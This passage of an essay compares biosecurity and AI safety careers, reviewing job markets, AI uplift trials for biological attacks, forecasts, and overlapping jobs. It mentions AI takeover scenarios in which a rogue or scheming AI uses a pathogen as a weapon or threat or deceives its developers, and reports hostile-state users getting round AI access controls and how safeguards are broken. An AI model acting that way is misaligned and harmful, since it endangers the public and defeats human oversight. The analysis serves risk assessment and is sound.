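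The mechanical engineer has the easiest choice of the five. In biosecurity, she could work on respirators, air filters and clean rooms without a new degree, because designing them is ordinary mechanical engineering. She might find useful work in AI safety, but she would be competing with people who have spent years on software.

The generalists Cotra suggests should leave AI safety for biosecurity may be the hardest to replace. AI safety organisations can hire an accountant from any field, but they usually want someone who already knows AI safety to run a research programme or recruit fellows, and few people have both that knowledge and senior experience. Generalists who move would also give up some career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective). A better first recruit for biosecurity would be someone from outside both fields who has managed a warehouse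 network or sold equipment to hospitals. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* includes a specific call for people with experience in supply chains and distribution.

### How open the jobs are

One young policy specialist complained on the EA Forum that advisers mislead students about getting into biosecurity. The specialist wrote that advisers recommend courses, short fellowships and side projects, and say another degree would waste time, but the full-time jobs go to people with doctorates or years of government experience. Even some fellowships have similar requirements. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity programme asks for a master's degree, a doctorate (finished or in progress), or at least three years of relevant work.

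A member of the 80,000 Hours job board team disagreed that employers were favouring experience, and posted counts of the biosecurity roles the board had listed in 2025. Of 287 roles, 44 (about 15%) were tagged "entry-level", meaning they were open to people with no experience. Another 100 were open to junior candidates, who have one to four years' experience, but not to beginners. So about half the roles were open to people with less than five years' experience.

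Those tags show who may apply, but the people who get the jobs may have much more experience. The young specialist replied that many of the entry-level listings were part-time projects or forms for registering interest, and that many "junior" jobs required a graduate degree or were also open to senior applicants. The specialist estimated that a young person without a PhD would have a real chance at no more than five or ten of the entry-level positions open at any one time. Neither side had figures on who was hired, but the complaint seems mostly right about complete beginners.

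Another forum user had heard that technical biosecurity jobs sometimes attract 50 or more qualified applicants each, and asked whether this was true. This rumour deserves little weight, but if it is even roughly right, it is consistent with the shortage Bakerlee describes, because many people can apply for laboratory and data jobs while nobody offers to organise a stockpile.

AI safety is also crowded at entry level. Many of its research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though the same people often apply to several. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish in 2026 will then need jobs in a field with too few senior staff to supervise them. One of the most prestigious programmes reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety, but the share may be lower for less selective programmes. Policy can be quicker to enter. *How I switched careers from software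 engineer to AI policy* describes a programmer who expected to need years of preparation but found a job within three months of leaving the old one.

### Long degrees and short timelines

A five-year doctorate begun in 2027 ends in 2032. Todd takes seriously the possibility that AI will do AI research by itself well before then, and cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance of this by the end of 2028. The organisers of the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship expect the means to cause a biological catastrophe to arrive before adequate defences do. They put this dangerous period somewhere in the next 3 to 15 years, so a new doctoral student could still be studying when it starts.

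The cost depends on how useful the later years would be. Suppose that a graduate would have ten useful working years after 2032, and that her doctoral research does no good in itself. The degree is worth the delay if:

*extra good done per later year × 10 × chance that those years still matter > five years of ordinary work*

To be worthwhile, the doctorate has to make her 1.5 times as effective if the later years are certain to matter, twice as effective if there is an even chance that they matter, and 3.5 times as effective if the chance is one in five. If her doctoral research does half as much good as an ordinary job, she needs only half as much extra effectiveness.

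The technical guide from 80,000 Hours argues that timelines shouldn't affect the decision much, because fit matters more, the dates are very uncertain, and a student can do useful research or drop out. But the guide was written with transformative AI by the end of the 2030s in mind, and its argument is weaker if transformative AI might come by 2030. Todd adds that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official has influence now, while a new graduate may have so little that preparing for a slower scenario makes sense.

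A doctorate is still the usual route to leading AI research, and some laboratory jobs in biosecurity require one. Anyone who could do useful work without a doctorate should probably try that first.

### Cheap tests of fit

Bloom's method is worth copying, and biosecurity is easier to sample than it was in 2022. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs an introductory course, and several fellowships now offer a few months of supervised work. Todd suggests asking people at a target organisation how someone with your skills could help, and what to do over the next three months to become a strong candidate. An aspiring theorist in AI safety could spend 10 to 100 hours reading about one problem, and as long again trying to solve it. A mechanical engineer could seal a bedroom with tape and household filters, and measure the result with a particle meter that costs about $70.

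Mark Xu's essay *Be Specific About Your Career* recommends comparing the specific jobs you would do rather than whole fields. His example is Alice, who is choosing between biosecurity research and building the EA community, and has been asking which cause is larger or more neglected. Xu wants her to ask where she would work, who would supervise her and what her thesis would be about. Xu says that if she can't tell a plausible story about how her own work would help, she doesn't yet know enough about the job.

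A programmer could compare two job advertisements. In June 2026 SecureBio wanted engineers to cut the time it takes to process a batch of genetic data from about twelve hours to two. Bloom's team in London has advertised, in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for people to automate its experiments and build its research tools. The programmer can ask each team what it couldn't do without another engineer, and who would get the job if she turned it down. She can also apply to both, since one may reject her.

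## Does AI-enabled biological risk remove the need to choose?

Some employers would let that programmer work on both problems. SecureBio tests both AI models and sewage, and the UK AI Security Institute also studies whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. If there were enough jobs like these, people might not have to choose a field.

80,000 Hours describes three links between the fields. First, AI may help people cause outbreaks. Second, an AI system that escaped human control could use a pathogen as a weapon or a bargaining threat, and would need relatively few resources to do so. Third, officials in both fields have to weigh the benefits of a new technology against its dangers, which is one reason policy staff can move between the fields fairly easily. There is now a lot of evidence about the first link, but the second still rests mostly on argument.

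### How much does AI help an attacker?

Researchers call AI's help "uplift", meaning how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the internet alone. Biosecurity experts used to be reassured that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people can't get from a textbook. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures part of that know-how by asking why an experiment went wrong. In early 2025, virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities and the best human teams scored about 40%, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity policy. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model scored 57%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of the model.

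These scores don't show that anyone could carry out an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, describes the test as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. A written test also can't measure practical skills such as pipetting.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of building a virus. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the biological safety filters off, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

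The people with AI tended to get further before failing, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

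Bad advice from the models explains some of the gap between the two trials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory trial's chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often been wrong on important points. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. That is a good reason to repeat the trial, but we don't know how many novices would now succeed.

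Anthropic has also run trials with PhD-level biologists. Wiblin's summary says Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help and Claude 4 Opus a meaningful amount, while those using Claude 4.5 Opus came close to a danger threshold the company had set in advance. Later results were less consistent. In a trial of written virology protocols, *Section 2* reports an average of 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, the assessors found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily improved by AI. Anthropic concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel weapon.

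Some of the concern is about specialised models trained on genetic data. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that a team led by Brian Hie at Stanford used two such models to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The team built 285 of the designs. Of these, 16 worked, and some killed bacteria better than a well-known natural phage. This was expert work on a very small virus, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do, but it shows that AI can design a working genome unlike any in nature. Moulange points out that most specialised biology models are free to download, so the safeguards on commercial chatbots don't cover them.

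### What forecasters make of the evidence

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the survey mentioned earlier, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with the safeguards described earlier.

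The institute later asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 27% success rate with AI, about five times the actual rate. Among the forecasters who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

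So experts underestimated how quickly AI would pass the written test, and many then overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Moulange estimates a 1–2% chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026, which is at least five times the forecasters' revised figure for 2028. None of these numbers can directly replace the 1–3% existential risk from biology in Cotra's comparison, because an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is very far from ending civilisation.

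### Novices or people with some expertise?

Moulange thinks the field has spent too much effort studying novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. He is more worried about people and groups with intermediate ability, such as someone with a doctorate in one relevant speciality but gaps in others. A complete beginner may fail however good the AI's advice is, and a well-equipped state laboratory may not need it. He compares this with AI coding tools, which help experienced programmers far more than people who have never written a program.

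Which actors AI helps most also depends on how difficult the task is. Wiblin suggested that only a state programme would be close enough to making mirror bacteria for AI to make the difference, while novices might gain most on the simplest attacks.

The number of people in each group who would attempt an attack also matters. Suppose AI raises a skilled attacker's chance of success from 5% to 20%, and a novice's from 0.1% to 0.2%. The increase is 150 times larger for the skilled attacker, but AI would still add more risk through novices if more than 150 of them made an attempt for every skilled person who did. Moulange's argument therefore needs an estimate of how many people in each group would try, as well as evidence about whom AI helps.

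Sceptics think that very few people would attempt a biological attack. People have warned about bioterrorism for decades, but there have been few known attempts and even fewer successes. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Moulange replies that intent is low but not zero. The Soviet Union probably produced smallpox as a weapon, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both had biological programmes. He says AI could now help people avoid some of the terrorists' mistakes. He adds that the best evidence about recent attempts is classified.

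The Soviet example is a poor answer to the sceptics, because that programme employed tens of thousands of people and needed no AI. The terrorist groups are better evidence, but there are only two, and outsiders can't check the classified record. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard, since some forms of misuse need only foundational skills. If so, the lack of attacks is due more to motive than to ability, and AI doesn't obviously change people's motives.

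Recent cases give Moulange some support. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts between December and August to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers sought help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that people linked to hostile states were doing serious research and routinely getting round its access controls, not as a sign of imminent attack. These people were plainly not novices, although a company looking for sophisticated users may be more likely to notice them.

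### Jobs that serve both fields

The jobs where the fields overlap suit biologists and machine-learning engineers in different ways. The division below is based partly on job advertisements and partly on inference from the work itself.

| Work | What a biologist would do | What a machine-learning engineer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological evaluations | Write realistic questions and judge whether an answer would help an attacker | Build the tests and make sure the model is performing at its best |
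| Safeguards at AI companies | Separate dangerous requests from ordinary science | Train the classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and test them |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Decide which sequences are dangerous and review suspicious orders | Improve the software that recognises them, including AI-designed variants |
| AIxBio policy | Explain which abilities matter, and learn how companies develop AI | Explain what safeguards can and can't do, and learn how governments regulate biology |

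A typical job spanning both fields is head of biology at Gray Swan, an AI security company, which Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has listed under both biosecurity and AI safety. The job involved designing tests for misuse, turning biological expertise into training data and classifiers, and building a team of specialists. Anthropic was looking for a research manager in biological safety, and SecureBio for a senior scientist. Gray Swan also advertised for a machine-learning researcher. The biology posts were senior, so the overlap may not be an easy way into either field for a new graduate.

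Moulange says these employers need people with a security mindset, who can think about what different attackers want and can be trusted with dangerous information. He especially wants people from national security and intelligence. Operations staff are also useful. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* names a shortage of talent, especially in operations, as the main barrier to more trials like the one with 153 novices, followed by cost. It also calls for pilot studies with experts, which will be harder to run.

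An engineer considering work on safeguards should ask how long it will stay useful. Moulange says the UK institute's best testers now need hours instead of minutes to break the protections on leading commercial models. He is much less hopeful about models that anyone can download and modify. The best protection he describes is to train a model without the dangerous data, but he expects the cost of undoing that to fall about a hundredfold in two years. He would give a technical group 12 months to find something better, then move the resources elsewhere if it failed.

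DNA-synthesis screening works whichever AI model the attacker used, because someone with a design still needs the physical material. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that US rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier. Moulange's former colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience calculated that compulsory screening would be worth its cost even if only the UK required it. Much of the remaining work is therefore legal and diplomatic, and someone who has handled export controls might be as useful as a biologist.

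### Defences that work against any attacker

People in all of these jobs try to stop someone from getting a pathogen, and they will sometimes fail. Snyder-Beattie puts more weight on respirators, clean air and early detection, which help whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, a state, an accident or an AI system.

He accepts that attackers have a large cost advantage if defenders rely on vaccines. In his interview with Wiblin, he estimated that vaccinating a population against smallpox could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making a similar virus. But he thinks defenders have the advantage when they can physically separate people from the pathogen. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes, with an attacker who can infect the first. The defender may not be able to save that person, but can build a wall to protect the other nine.

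AI could help someone design a virus that evades a vaccine, but the virus would still have to get through a respirator's filter. Snyder-Beattie hopes to bring the price of a reusable respirator down to $10. If each had a shelf life of 20 years, this would come to 50 cents per person per year, and covering the whole US population would cost roughly a hundredth of what the country spends on missile defence.

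Anyone who can't decide what to make of the uplift trials has a strong reason to choose physical defences. A mechanical engineer working on respirators doesn't need to know whether novices or experts are the greater danger, and the respirators will still be useful against a natural pandemic if AI turns out to help attackers very little. Detection systems share some of this advantage, provided they look for unfamiliar genetic material as well as known pathogens.

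Some people in AI safety think such defences are futile against the threat they care about most, because a superintelligent AI would find a way round them. Moulange replies that even a very capable AI would need DNA, equipment and either human helpers or an automated laboratory. Wiblin adds that AI may improve gradually, in which case a rogue system would be only somewhat ahead of its human and AI opponents. Every extra obstacle would then make an attack less likely to work, and perhaps less likely to start. Their argument is persuasive for an AI that is only somewhat ahead, but much weaker for one that can design new weapons faster than people can understand them, and nobody knows which kind to expect.

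### Counting the same risk twice

If biodefence could stop some AI takeovers, Cotra's comparison understates its value. Cotra guessed that her biological figure includes people using AI to make worse pathogens but excludes AI takeovers. Takeovers that use a pathogen count only towards her AI figure. She thought this tilted the comparison somewhat, but not hugely, towards AI, since biological weapons are "just one path to AI takeover".

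The size of the correction depends on how many takeovers would involve a pathogen. Take the earlier midpoints of 25% and 2%, treat all the AI risk as takeover, and suppose that a tenth of takeovers use a pathogen:

*AI takeover using a pathogen: 25% × 0.1 = 2.5 percentage points*

*Risk that biodefence could reduce: 2% + 2.5% = 4.5%*

The risk that biosecurity can address has more than doubled. The figure for AI safety stays at 25%, because making AI systems safe would prevent those takeovers too. The 2.5 points count toward both careers when comparing them, but only once in the total risk, which is still about 27%.

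With the same headcounts as before and equal tractability, AI safety's 1.8-to-1 lead becomes a 1.2-to-1 lead for biosecurity. A correction in the other direction makes little difference, because if safeguards on AI models could address half of the 2% biological risk, the AI column would rise only from 25% to 26%.

But the 4.5% is an upper bound, because an AI that couldn't use a pathogen might turn to cyberattacks, manipulation or conventional weapons. Biodefence prevents a takeover only if those alternatives would fail. The next table shows how much this could lower the figure.

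| Takeovers that use a pathogen | AI never finds another way | AI finds another way half the time | AI finds another way nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Biosecurity ahead, 1.2 to 1 | AI safety ahead, 1.1 to 1 | AI safety ahead, 1.6 to 1 |
| 30% | Biosecurity ahead, 2.6 to 1 | Biosecurity ahead, 1.6 to 1 | AI safety ahead, 1.3 to 1 |

The two fields come out equal if perfect biodefence would prevent about 6.5% of AI takeovers, but nobody has a good estimate of that share. The calculation also assumes that biodefence works as well against a scheming AI as against other threats, which is probably too optimistic. Cotra seems right that the correction is real but modest, though even a modest correction could change a comparison this close.

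### Which part of the choice remains

Even if a tenth of AI takeovers used a pathogen and biodefence stopped all of those, 22.5 of the 25 percentage points of AI risk would be left for AI safety work to reduce. Respirators don't protect against an AI system that takes control of computer networks, and a classifier that blocks questions about viruses doesn't stop the model from deceiving its developers.

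Someone mainly worried about people using AI to cause a pandemic largely no longer has to choose between the fields. AIxBio jobs and work on physical defences both address that problem, so she can take whichever suits her. Someone mainly worried about misaligned AI still has to choose. An AIxBio job could teach him to test models and build monitoring systems, skills he could later take to a team working on misalignment. But while he is in the job, most of the good he does will come from preventing pandemics, and he should compare it with AI safety work on that basis.
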